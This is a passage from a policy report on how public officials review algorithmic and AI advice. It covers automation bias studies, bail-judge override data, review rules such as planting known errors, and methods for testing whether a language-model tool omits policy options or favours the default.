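An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. The main cause was that judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less political protection from it. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

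An office that looked only at each judge's decisions could miss such a gap. If one judge follows 60% of recommendations for everyone and another follows 30% for everyone, neither treats the groups differently, but the group that mostly comes before the second judge is worse off. The office therefore needs to break down override rates by group across all officials, as well as by individual official.

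The effect on release may also have faded. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that the number of people released before trial rose by 13% after the 2011 change, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by 2016.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

Judges in Kentucky followed a recommendation that the legislature had chosen deliberately. Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people follow automated advice even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

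*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as AI output. Half the participants only had to mark any wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones.

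Participants who had to enter a correction missed more errors than those who did not have to, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy was about two thirds in both groups. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could catch only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. If benefit officers behave similarly, they will be more likely to spot a wrong date of birth than a misapplied rule, the kind of error that made Robodebt unlawful.

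Experts also sometimes follow wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI tool. The tool improved their results overall. But in about 7% of the assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to the tool's wrong answer. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

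Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which had run the same test in nine countries.

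| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that an office should tell its staff how a tool performed in tests and train them to use that information.

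The study cannot prove that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task during practice, when they got 77% correct and the civilians 52%, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets were more careful with wrong advice, but they were not more willing to accept correct advice.

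People may also behave differently in their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did a task from their own work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The studies are few and very different, but the comparison is a good reason not to apply percentages from crowdworkers directly to caseworkers. Caseworkers know more and have more at stake, but they may also have a long queue of files.

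### Why an override rate says little by itself

Override rates differ widely between offices that use advisory tools. From 2014 Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital-rights group Panoptykon. In Kentucky, by contrast, the share of cases in which judges followed the recommendation rose by 15 points from 31%, so they still departed from it in roughly half the cases it covered.

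A low override rate can mean that officials are rubber-stamping the tool's advice or that the tool is accurate. The best evidence on the quality of overrides is discouraging, so a high rate may not reflect sound independent judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who often overrode a tool's advice to release or detain.

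A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool alone would have. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the other 10% of judges beat the tool. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for similar defendants, so an auditor could not have told them apart from override rates alone.

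The better judges made better use of information the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

#### What to measure instead

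An office needs to know whether its officials override the tool when it is wrong. Suppose four offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. An override reverses the recommendation, so it corrects an error if the tool was wrong and introduces one if the tool was right.

| Office | Overrides | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
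|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |

Offices A and B both override 10% of the advice, but A removes more than half of the errors while B nearly doubles them. Office B would do equally well if it picked its overrides at random. Office D catches the most errors but has the worst result, because it also rejects so much good advice.

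The number of wrong final decisions equals the tool's errors, minus those the official corrects, plus the cases where the official overrides correct advice. Overrides therefore help only if more than half of them correct errors, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly stopping a benefit does more harm than wrongly paying it, the office should count the two types of mistake separately and give the first more weight.

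To fill in such a table, the office must find out which advice was wrong. Appeals are a poor guide because many people never appeal, and later outcomes may be missing for the same reason as in the bail study. A better method is to draw a random sample of cases and have an experienced colleague decide them without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. The sample has to be fairly large. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a sample of 500 will contain about 50 errors. An office that catches 40 of them has a catch rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

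A pilot may also be a poor guide to later use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three reasons why a judge's willingness to follow advice could change. It might rise when the judge sees advice in more cases, and fall when the tool flags too many people as high-risk or when the judge notices its errors. In one trial in Wisconsin, a judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases, and might have responded differently if shown a score in every case. The model assumes these effects and does not measure them, but they are a reason to repeat the check after the full launch and whenever the office changes a threshold.

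### When a plain recommendation is right

A recommendation makes sense when a body with the authority to set policy has already decided what should happen and wants officials to do it more often. Kentucky's legislature was in that position, and its recommendation changed practice while leaving judges free to depart from it. Anyone who disagreed with the choice of 14 points could take it up with the legislature.

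The bail results also support giving a recommendation when the decision depends on a prediction the office can verify and the tool has beaten most of the office's staff in a fair test. If they saw only a score, many officials might replace a good estimate with a worse one. A recommendation also makes sense when time is short, particularly if the decision is easy to reverse. In all these cases the screen should show the prediction and the rule separately, for example "moderate risk; the 2011 law recommends release at this level", so that the official can dispute either one.

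The case for recommending a single option is much weaker for policy-level advice. No later outcome will prove that the county in the Route 14 example should have chosen the on-request bus, because the answer depends on how much the county values savings, access to the hospital and the current drivers' jobs. A recommendation would settle those trade-offs before the councillors had discussed them. A list of options with evidence for and against each suits such a decision better, provided the list is complete.

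A tool can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of healthcare staff, found that this limited the harm from wrong advice but led staff to miss more real problems (false negatives). Staff may read silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a tool that withholds advice should display a notice that it has not assessed the case.

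### Four rules for the review

#### Judge first, then see the advice

The official reads the file, records a provisional decision, sees the tool's output and then confirms or changes the decision. The software must lock the provisional decision, or staff will learn to look at the advice first.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its advice before forming a view, and that forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions. But answering first also makes people hold on to their initial answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. The West Point participants also answered first, which may partly explain why they rejected so much correct advice. Requiring officials to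 answer first is therefore most useful when the tool makes many errors or its errors do serious harm, and can be counterproductive when the tool outperforms most of the staff.

The recorded answers let the office measure how far the advice moved the official. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure for numerical judgements, the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

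If an official first estimates that a family needs 40 hours of support, the tool advises 80 and the official settles on 60, the official has moved 20 of the 40 hours towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means the official adopted it fully. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, though family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI tool's advice. No weight is good in itself, so the office should compare the weight officials gave to advice that was right with the weight they gave to advice that was wrong.

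#### Require reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC is part of a programme of business rules that recommend which immigration action staff could consider next. The Home Office says this saves staff time searching for the next case. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that, according to training manuals, officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but did not have to explain accepting one.

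That design makes agreement the easier choice. The result from Beck and colleagues suggests that when only rejecting advice takes extra work, people reject it less often, even when rejection is justified. Kentucky also asked for reasons only from judges who departed from the advice, though a word or two on the phone was enough.

The campaign group Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about the Home Office's tools in *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). Outsiders have limited means of checking how one of these tools, IPIC, works. In November 2024 the ICO decided that the Home Office could withhold parts of the rules, because the law exempts information that would prejudice immigration controls.

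An office can equalise the effort by asking in either case for one sentence that names a fact in the file that supports the decision and does not come from the tool. An official could write, for example, "the March payslip shows the same earnings as the employer's return", but "I agree with the assessment" would not be enough. Officials must write the sentence themselves, since a language model could produce an acceptable one for every file.

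Some experimental evidence supports holding people to account. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study did not directly test written reasons in a benefits office. If officials' written reasons become identical from one file to the next, the rule requiring them has stopped working.

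#### Set a minimum time

Under time pressure, the pathology experts did not follow wrong advice more often, but their answers were further from the truth when they followed it. They also relied more on the tool in general. Giving officials more time should therefore reduce the size of such errors, but it cannot ensure that they read the file.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that forced a delay, made people decide first, or made them ask for the advice. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office should not choose its procedure by staff satisfaction alone. Time spent was a poor sign of whether an answer was right in the study by Beck and colleagues, where crowdworkers took 55 seconds on average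 for both right and wrong answers.

A minimum time also has to fit the workload. At 20 minutes a file, 30 files take ten hours, so an official with a target of 30 a day cannot comply. The DOGE plan to review AI-drafted rules in 12 minutes each had the same problem on a larger scale. An office should measure how long careful staff need for a file without the tool's advice, set the caseload accordingly and check files that were approved very fast.

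#### Plant known errors

Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. An office can add invented cases with wrong advice to an official's queue. Because the office knows the right answer to each invented case, it can calculate how often the official catches the wrong advice. The software has to remove each invented case before anyone pays a benefit or sends a letter.

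Seeing errors can also make people more careful. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system. Those who saw the tool fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though this did not remove the risk entirely. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three AI suggestions were wrong, but nobody had told their participants that these were errors. An office that wants its staff to learn should therefore tell them the result soon after each planted case.

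Errors planted to test staff should resemble the ones that do harm. Misspelt names are easy to catch and would inflate the catch rate, so most planted cases should contain a misapplied rule or a missing document. Planted errors should also be rare enough not to make a good tool look unreliable. Some planted cases should contain correct advice that looks surprising, because otherwise staff could score well by rejecting everything unusual.

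### Whether human review can legitimise a bad tool

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, doubts that rules like these can justify using the tools they apply to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. Officials struggle to judge the quality of a tool's advice and to decide when to override it. The policies then do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty or controversial tool. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off on the decision.

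Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to show that the tool is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve that case before the agency used the tool.

Some legal scholars reply that correcting errors is only one purpose of human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as treating people with dignity, giving reasons and slowing down a process that would otherwise run too fast. A caseworker who rarely improves on a fraud score may still be the only person a claimant can tell about a hospital stay. But an agency that relies on this argument should say so and not also present the caseworker as a safeguard against errors.

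Another reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an office can change. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. In the humanities-grants case, the acting chairman had the knowledge and the power to intervene but let DOGE decide, and better information on the screen would not have changed his choice.

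In the bail study, most judges made the results worse, as Green would expect, but one in ten improved on the tool, so useful review is possible. Before buying a tool, an office can test whether its own staff can review it usefully by giving them realistic caseloads with planted errors. If the staff catch only 10 errors out of 100, the office should judge the tool as if the tool would decide alone.

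## Producing a full set of options and keeping it

Even a careful reviewer can choose only among the options in the file. Officials had this problem long before AI, when consultants or their own staff drew up the list, and governments responded by requiring them to consider alternatives. A buyer can use these requirements as a specification for an advisory tool, because they cover which options must appear, what can rule an option out and how to treat current policy.

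### Three older duties to consider alternatives

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. Until 2023, the statute required only "alternatives to the proposed action". The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, requires "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The statement must also analyse the environmental harm of a "no action alternative", in which the agency does not carry out the proposal.

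An agency therefore has to examine inaction rather than assume it is harmless. But the wording mentions only the negative effects of not acting. A tool should describe both the benefits and the harms of the default option, under the same headings as every other option.

Agencies now have more freedom in how they apply NEPA. For decades they followed regulations from the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The original regulations covered even reasonable alternatives outside an agency's jurisdiction. The council withdrew its regulations in February 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress may change the statute again. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*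 (2026) would do so, and its sponsors hoped to pass it in the Senate after the November elections, according to Law360's *Senate Leaders Unveil Project Permitting Overhaul*.

Courts have also become more lenient. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a 3,600-page environmental impact statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah, which did not fully analyse the effects of extra oil drilling and refining. The Court told judges to defer to an agency's choices about effects and feasible alternatives if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". It also stressed that NEPA requires a procedure but no particular result, so an agency that has examined the alternatives may still choose the most harmful one. A public body that wants a full set of options from its tool should therefore specify a stricter duty than US courts now enforce.

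In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal road-safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it repealed a safety standard without considering an alternative. The standard required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and most planned to fit belts that people could detach and leave detached. In 1981 the agency decided that such belts might bring little benefit at a cost of about $1 billion, and repealed the standard. It never considered keeping the standard and requiring airbags, although it still thought airbags were effective.

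In court, lawyers offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of installing them in small cars. The Court refused to consider reasons that the agency had not given when it made the decision. It also faulted the agency for dismissing a belt that could not be detached together with a device that stopped the car from running unless people buckled up. The agency had put both in the same category, although the belt did not stop the car from running. A language model can make the same mistake if it condenses twenty suggestions into five headings and then rejects a whole heading.

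*State Farm* does not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative. The agency in that case had to consider airbags because the existing standard already allowed them. The judgment also gives current policy some weight, since an agency that repeals a rule must explain itself more fully than one that never made a rule. If there is a presumption, the Court wrote, it is against changes that the record does not justify. An agency with good reasons may still repeal a rule.

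UK government departments must follow the guidance in *The Green Book (2026)* when they propose significant spending. Officials first draw up a longlist, then cut it to about five options for detailed analysis. They must drop any option that does not meet the objectives, except "business as usual", which always stays on the shortlist as a benchmark, even when it is unacceptable. They must also describe business as usual fairly, including how people and public bodies would adapt if the government did nothing new.

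The guidance warns against setting business as usual to zero and showing only how the other options differ from it. Suppose renewing the Route 14 contract costs £600,000 a year and an on-request bus costs £640,000. If the tool shows only "£40,000 more" for the on-request bus, a councillor can't see that the renewal itself costs £600,000.

The Green Book recommends building the longlist by splitting a proposal into five categories: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. Officials list several choices in each category, rate each choice, record the reason for the rating and drop the choices that would not work. In the guidance's example of a road programme, the new choices can form 576 combinations before any are dropped and 36 afterwards. About four of these then go on the shortlist, along with business as usual.

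The four options on a typical shortlist may not differ much. They are the minimum that would meet the objectives, a preferred option, and a more and a less ambitious version of the preferred option. Officials may add options of a different kind, but a shortlist can follow the guidance and still contain only versions of one idea.

### Searching for the plan most unlike the best one

Planners have a method for finding options that differ in kind. The US engineer E. Downey Brill made the case for it in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). An optimisation model finds the plan that scores best on the aims its designers wrote into it. Public decisions involve other aims, such as fairness between districts, so a plan that scores slightly worse in the model may be better in reality. Brill, Chang and Hopkins turned this idea into a procedure in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*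 (1982). The planner finds the highest-scoring plan, decides how much lower another plan may score, and searches within that limit for the plan most unlike the first.

Suppose a county is choosing which of four districts will have an evening bus. The last column shows the number of districts where a plan differs from plan 1, either by adding the bus or removing it.

| Plan | Annual cost | Districts served | Cost above plan 1 | Districts treated differently |
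|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400,000 | North, East | – | – |
| 2 | £404,000 | North, East, South | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | £412,000 | North, South | 3% | 2 |
| 4 | £416,000 | East | 4% | 1 |
| 5 | £418,000 | South, West | 4.5% | 4 |
| 6 | £432,000 | All four | 8% | 2 |

If the county accepts a cost up to 5% above that of the cheapest plan, the limit is £420,000 and plans 1 to 5 remain. Plan 5 differs most from plan 1, because it serves exactly the two districts that plan 1 leaves out. A tool that showed only the three cheapest plans would have shown none with a bus for West, although the county could provide one for £18,000 more than the cheapest plan if North and East went without.

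With six plans, an official can do this by hand. A real model may allow millions of plans, so the software runs a second search. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if a plan serves district *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *c*\* be the lowest cost. The software looks for the plan with the smallest sum of *x*ᵢ over the districts in the cheapest plan, subject to cost ≤ 1.05*c*\* and any other requirements. Here the sum is *x*(North) + *x*(East), which is 2 for plan 2, 1 for plans 3 and 4, and 0 for plan 5. To find a third plan, the software adds the districts of plan 5 to the sum and searches again.

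The method looks for plans that differ from each other, and these are not always good. Many councillors would prefer plan 2, which serves an extra district for only £4,000, but the search skips it because it resembles plan 1. The 5% limit also excludes plan 6, the only one that serves everyone. This limit is a policy choice, so the tool should display it and let officials change it. Five per cent may often be too strict. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2016), Evelina Trutnevyte modelled the UK electricity system from 1990 to 2014 and found that its actual development cost 9% to 23% more than the cheapest path in the model.

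### When equally accurate models disagree

Predictions about individuals raise a similar problem. A developer can usually use the same data to train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. An office that sees only one model's output about a person can't tell whether an equally accurate model would have given different advice.

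Suppose two models each classify 90 of the same 100 benefit claims correctly, and both are wrong about the same four claims. Each model is then wrong about six claims that the other gets right, so 12 of the 100 claimants would get different advice depending on which model the office had installed. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between the models, since it is the same for both. They may differ only because their training started from different random numbers.

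In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun used records of reoffending from Florida to measure how often similarly accurate models disagree. They compared the most accurate model with others that were at most 1% less accurate. One of these gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people, and for 44% of people at least one of them did. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper and colleagues repeatedly trained models on resampled versions of the same data. For some people, the predictions varied so much that they were effectively arbitrary. The researchers propose combining the models and withholding a prediction when they disagree too much.

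An office could ask its provider to train 20 models of similar accuracy and show the official how many give the same result. If 19 of the 20 flag a claim, the choice of model hardly matters. If only 11 flag it, the tool should show that similarly accurate models gave different results and list the possible actions without recommending one. Agreement does not prove that the advice is right, because all 20 models may have learned the same bias from old records.

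A single model can be defended on the grounds that it applies the same rule to everyone. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), object when that rule is arbitrary and excludes someone across a whole sector, though they accept that an arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects. This is a serious concern for public bodies because a claimant usually has only one benefits office, whereas a borrower whom one bank rejects can try another.

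### A procedure for language models

A language model can list dozens of policy options in seconds, but the list may have systematic weaknesses. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in a Chinese social security journal. They gave the rest to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, asked for new recommendations, and had experts compare these with the originals. The models were good at systematic policy design but weak at balancing stakeholders' interests and controlling fiscal risk. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension. The sample is small and newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, but an office can easily ask two models to help guard against the weaknesses of either one.

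Officials should draw up the reference set before anyone opens the tool, because a fluent list from a model makes it harder to notice what is missing. They can collect options from earlier papers, other authorities, consultation responses and opposition parties' proposals. The office can later use the set to measure the tool's coverage.

Next, officials question the model from the positions of several stakeholders. For Route 14, these might be a patient without a car, a driver, the bus operator, the county's finance officer and the neighbouring county. Officials should start a new conversation for each position, because the model's earlier answers would influence later ones. They should ask for possible actions, because asking for opinions may produce only complaints. At least one request should rule out the default, for example: "Suppose the county cannot renew the present contract. What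 could it do?"

Officials and outsiders then add their own options. The parish council that surveyed villagers about Route 14 may know that most of them travel on only two days a week, which suggests a two-day service that the model had no basis for proposing. Staff should develop these additions as fully as the model's options. Otherwise, officials will be comparing a villager's one-line suggestion with a page of costs and dates from the model.

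In case-level work, this step belongs mainly in software design, because the same menu of actions will apply to thousands of claims. Caseworkers and welfare advisers can help write the menu, and each case should have a field for an action not on it. If officials keep entering the same action, the office should add it to the menu.

The last step is to record every dropped option with the reason, as the Green Book asks for its longlist. *State Farm* shows why officials should write the reason down when they drop the option, since a justification that they construct later may be worthless in court. For Route 14, the record might look like this:

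| Option | Who proposed it | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the present contract | Current policy | Kept | Shows what happens if the county changes nothing |
| On-request bus | Model, from a patient's position | Kept | Reaches the hospital at a similar cost |
| Service shared with the neighbouring county | Transport officer | Kept | The neighbouring county is willing to negotiate |
| Taxi subsidy | Parish council | Dropped | Only two taxis operate in the area; reconsider if this changes |
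| Close the line | Model, from the finance officer's position | Dropped | Leaves 60 regular passengers with no way to reach the hospital |

The audit trail should record a specific reason for rejecting each option. If the reason is that only two taxis operate in the area, a councillor can check it and reopen the question if a third arrives, which wouldn't be possible if the record said only "not feasible". The record also has to include options that the model produced but the software never displayed. If the model filters its own list, the office needs the unfiltered list, and an official should approve each removal.

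### The Empty Chair trial

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested whether a language model can raise perspectives that are missing from a discussion. They had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to play the parts of absent people, so they built a tool to do this with GPT-4o. They tried it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their university more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and the group included no university staff or local residents.

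The students spent half an hour in groups of four or five discussing possible questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed the conversation. It then generated three fictional people with a stake in the matter, such as a small business owner or a building maintenance worker. The students picked one and read what that person disagreed with and thought was missing. They could also ask the tool to write a question from that person's point of view.

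The students' average ratings, apparently on a seven-point scale, were highest for the tool's ability to start discussion of missing perspectives (6.16) and lowest for the questions it wrote (5.42). Some of its questions about costs for small businesses reached the experts in revised form, but the students rejected most of the others, and some complained that the questions were too general. A likely cause is the instruction in the published prompts to "keep the questions relatively general". The prompts also required at least one person with little interest in sustainability, so the designers had partly decided in advance which views were missing.

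After the session, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. Something other than the tool may have caused this, because they had taken part in other discussions that day and no group did the exercise without AI. Fulay and Roy also did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the fictional people represented them well. The trial shows that students found the tool useful, but it provides no evidence that the views the tool raised were accurate.

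One student feared that the tool could be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and could stifle them. The student suggested that it list missing points without inventing people, though other students liked the detailed biographies. Facilitators thought it might help to present the exercise openly as role-play. The student's worry is well founded, because Fulay and Roy cite research in which models predicted the opinions of minority groups less accurately and tended to caricature them. Offices often find these groups the hardest to reach, so a substitute for them is especially convenient.

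An office should therefore use such a tool to decide whom to contact. If the model generates a concern that a small business owner might have, an official can call three real owners and ask whether they share it. Until then, officials should label the concern as AI-generated in the file and not count it as a consultation response.

### Token options and overlong lists

A list of several options can still offer no real choice. In *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger described a bureaucratic tactic that leaves a policymaker with one real option, placed between two extremes. His classic example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. If an official who has already chosen a plan asks a language model for "two alternatives", it can produce such extremes in seconds.

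Some token options are easy to find because they are worse than another option in every respect. In the bus example, plan 4 costs more than plan 1 and serves fewer districts, so including it on a shortlist would only make plan 1 look good. Other token options have a real advantage but are described in so little detail that nobody would choose them. Officials can ask whether any person or organisation would seriously argue for an option and, if so, let them correct its description. They can also check that each option has the same amount of detail on costs, dates and risks. Business as usual should stay on the list, labelled as a comparator, even if nobody would argue for it.

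Too many options are also a problem. Comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for five options and 190 for 20. Research on whether more choice leads to worse decisions is mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely between studies. Most of these experiments involved far simpler choices than those in a policy paper, which takes time to read. About five options, as in the Green Book, is sensible for the main paper, provided that they differ in kind and that readers can open the full list with the reasons for each removal.

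### Objectives fixed before the search starts

Whoever writes the objective can exclude options before anyone lists them. NEPA covers only alternatives that meet the "purpose and need of the proposal", so an agency can exclude others by describing the purpose narrowly. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps had defined the purpose of a dam in Illinois as supplying two water users from a single source, which ruled out giving each user its own source. A federal appeals court rejected the Corps's analysis because the Corps had never examined whether a single source was necessary.

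HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) similarly found that business cases in Britain typically focus on how best to carry out a project rather than which project would most improve growth in an area. A tool given the project as its objective will have the same limitation, however many options it generates.

The Green Book recommends stating the objective as an outcome where possible. "Replace the Route 14 buses" allows only a choice between bus models, while "people without a car can reach the hospital by nine" also allows an on-request bus or a later clinic. Officials can run the search under two or three objectives and compare the lists of options, which Zhu and colleagues propose as a design pattern called "branch and compare goals". If an option appears under only one objective, officials can see how much the list depends on which objective they choose.

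Some searches should take the objective as given because an earlier decision settled it. In the Green Book's example, officials choosing a signalling system for a new railway do not have to justify the railway again. In such cases, the tool should display the objective, who set it and when, so that a reader who disagrees with the objective knows which decision to challenge.

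## Testing whether a tool omits options or favours the default

An office can test a tool by listing the serious options without the tool's help, then asking the tool for options and counting the matches. This reveals omissions, but a tool can list every serious option and still always put current policy first. To detect that bias, the office has to change one detail of the request and see whether the ranking changes.

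### Coverage and validity

Two formulas summarise the comparison:

coverage = options in both lists / options in the reference set

validity = options in both lists / options the tool names

Suppose the reference set for Route 14 has ten options. The tool names six, and five of them are in the set. Coverage is 5/10 = 0.50 and validity is 5/6 = 0.83.

Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A tool that named 40 options, nine of them in the set, would have a coverage of 0.90, but its validity would be only 0.23 and the official would have to read 31 other suggestions. A tool that named only the renewal of the contract would have a validity of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.10. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) observed this trade-off when five open models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a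 model's choice of words more random, the share of people's ideas that the models reached rose on average from 0.21 to 0.50, while the share of the models' ideas that resembled a person's fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

A tool can score low on validity because it suggested a good option that nobody had thought of. Its sixth option for Route 14 may be one of these, or it may be useless. An official should read every option outside the reference set and add the good ones before the next test.

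The tester also needs a rule for deciding when two descriptions mean the same option. A vague description such as "improve rural transport" resembles all ten options and could be counted as covering them all. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) solves a similar problem by accepting a match only if each item is the other's closest counterpart, then removing both from the comparison. With ten options, an official can apply this rule by hand.

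A second team of officials might do no better than a tool with a coverage of 0.50. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the models with a second group of people who gave the same number of answers. The second group covered 0.89 of the first group's ideas for the everyday objects, while the models averaged 0.35. An office could ask colleagues in a neighbouring county to write their own list, then compare the tool's coverage with theirs.

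### Who may draw up the reference set

Whoever draws up the reference set decides what counts as an omission. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on making models reflect different views, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a test must state whose judgements define success. They use an invented example to show how an average can mislead. Two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A.

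Coverage of 0.50 can hide the same problem if the tool names all five options from the finance office and none of the five from passengers. The office should record who proposed each option and calculate coverage separately for each group.

It is better for an official from another department to compile the test set and keep it from the provider until the test is over. The provider should not compile it, because it could then tune the tool to pass. The team that runs the current policy should not compile it alone, because it may list only variations on its own work.

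Other language models are a poor source for the set because they tend to miss the same things. When Yang and colleagues pooled the answers of several models, each additional model added few human ideas that the others had missed. The pool covered less than the second group of people did, although it contained more answers.

### OvertonBench and the range of people's views

OvertonBench measures how well a model's answers cover people's opinions, rather than policy options. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 60 questions and sorts people's opinions on each into clusters. A cluster counts as covered if it rates the model's answer above 4, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how well the answer represents its view. The score is the share of clusters covered.

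*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., December 2025 version) reports average scores of 0.35 to 0.41 for eight models, so a typical answer failed to represent more than half of the clusters.

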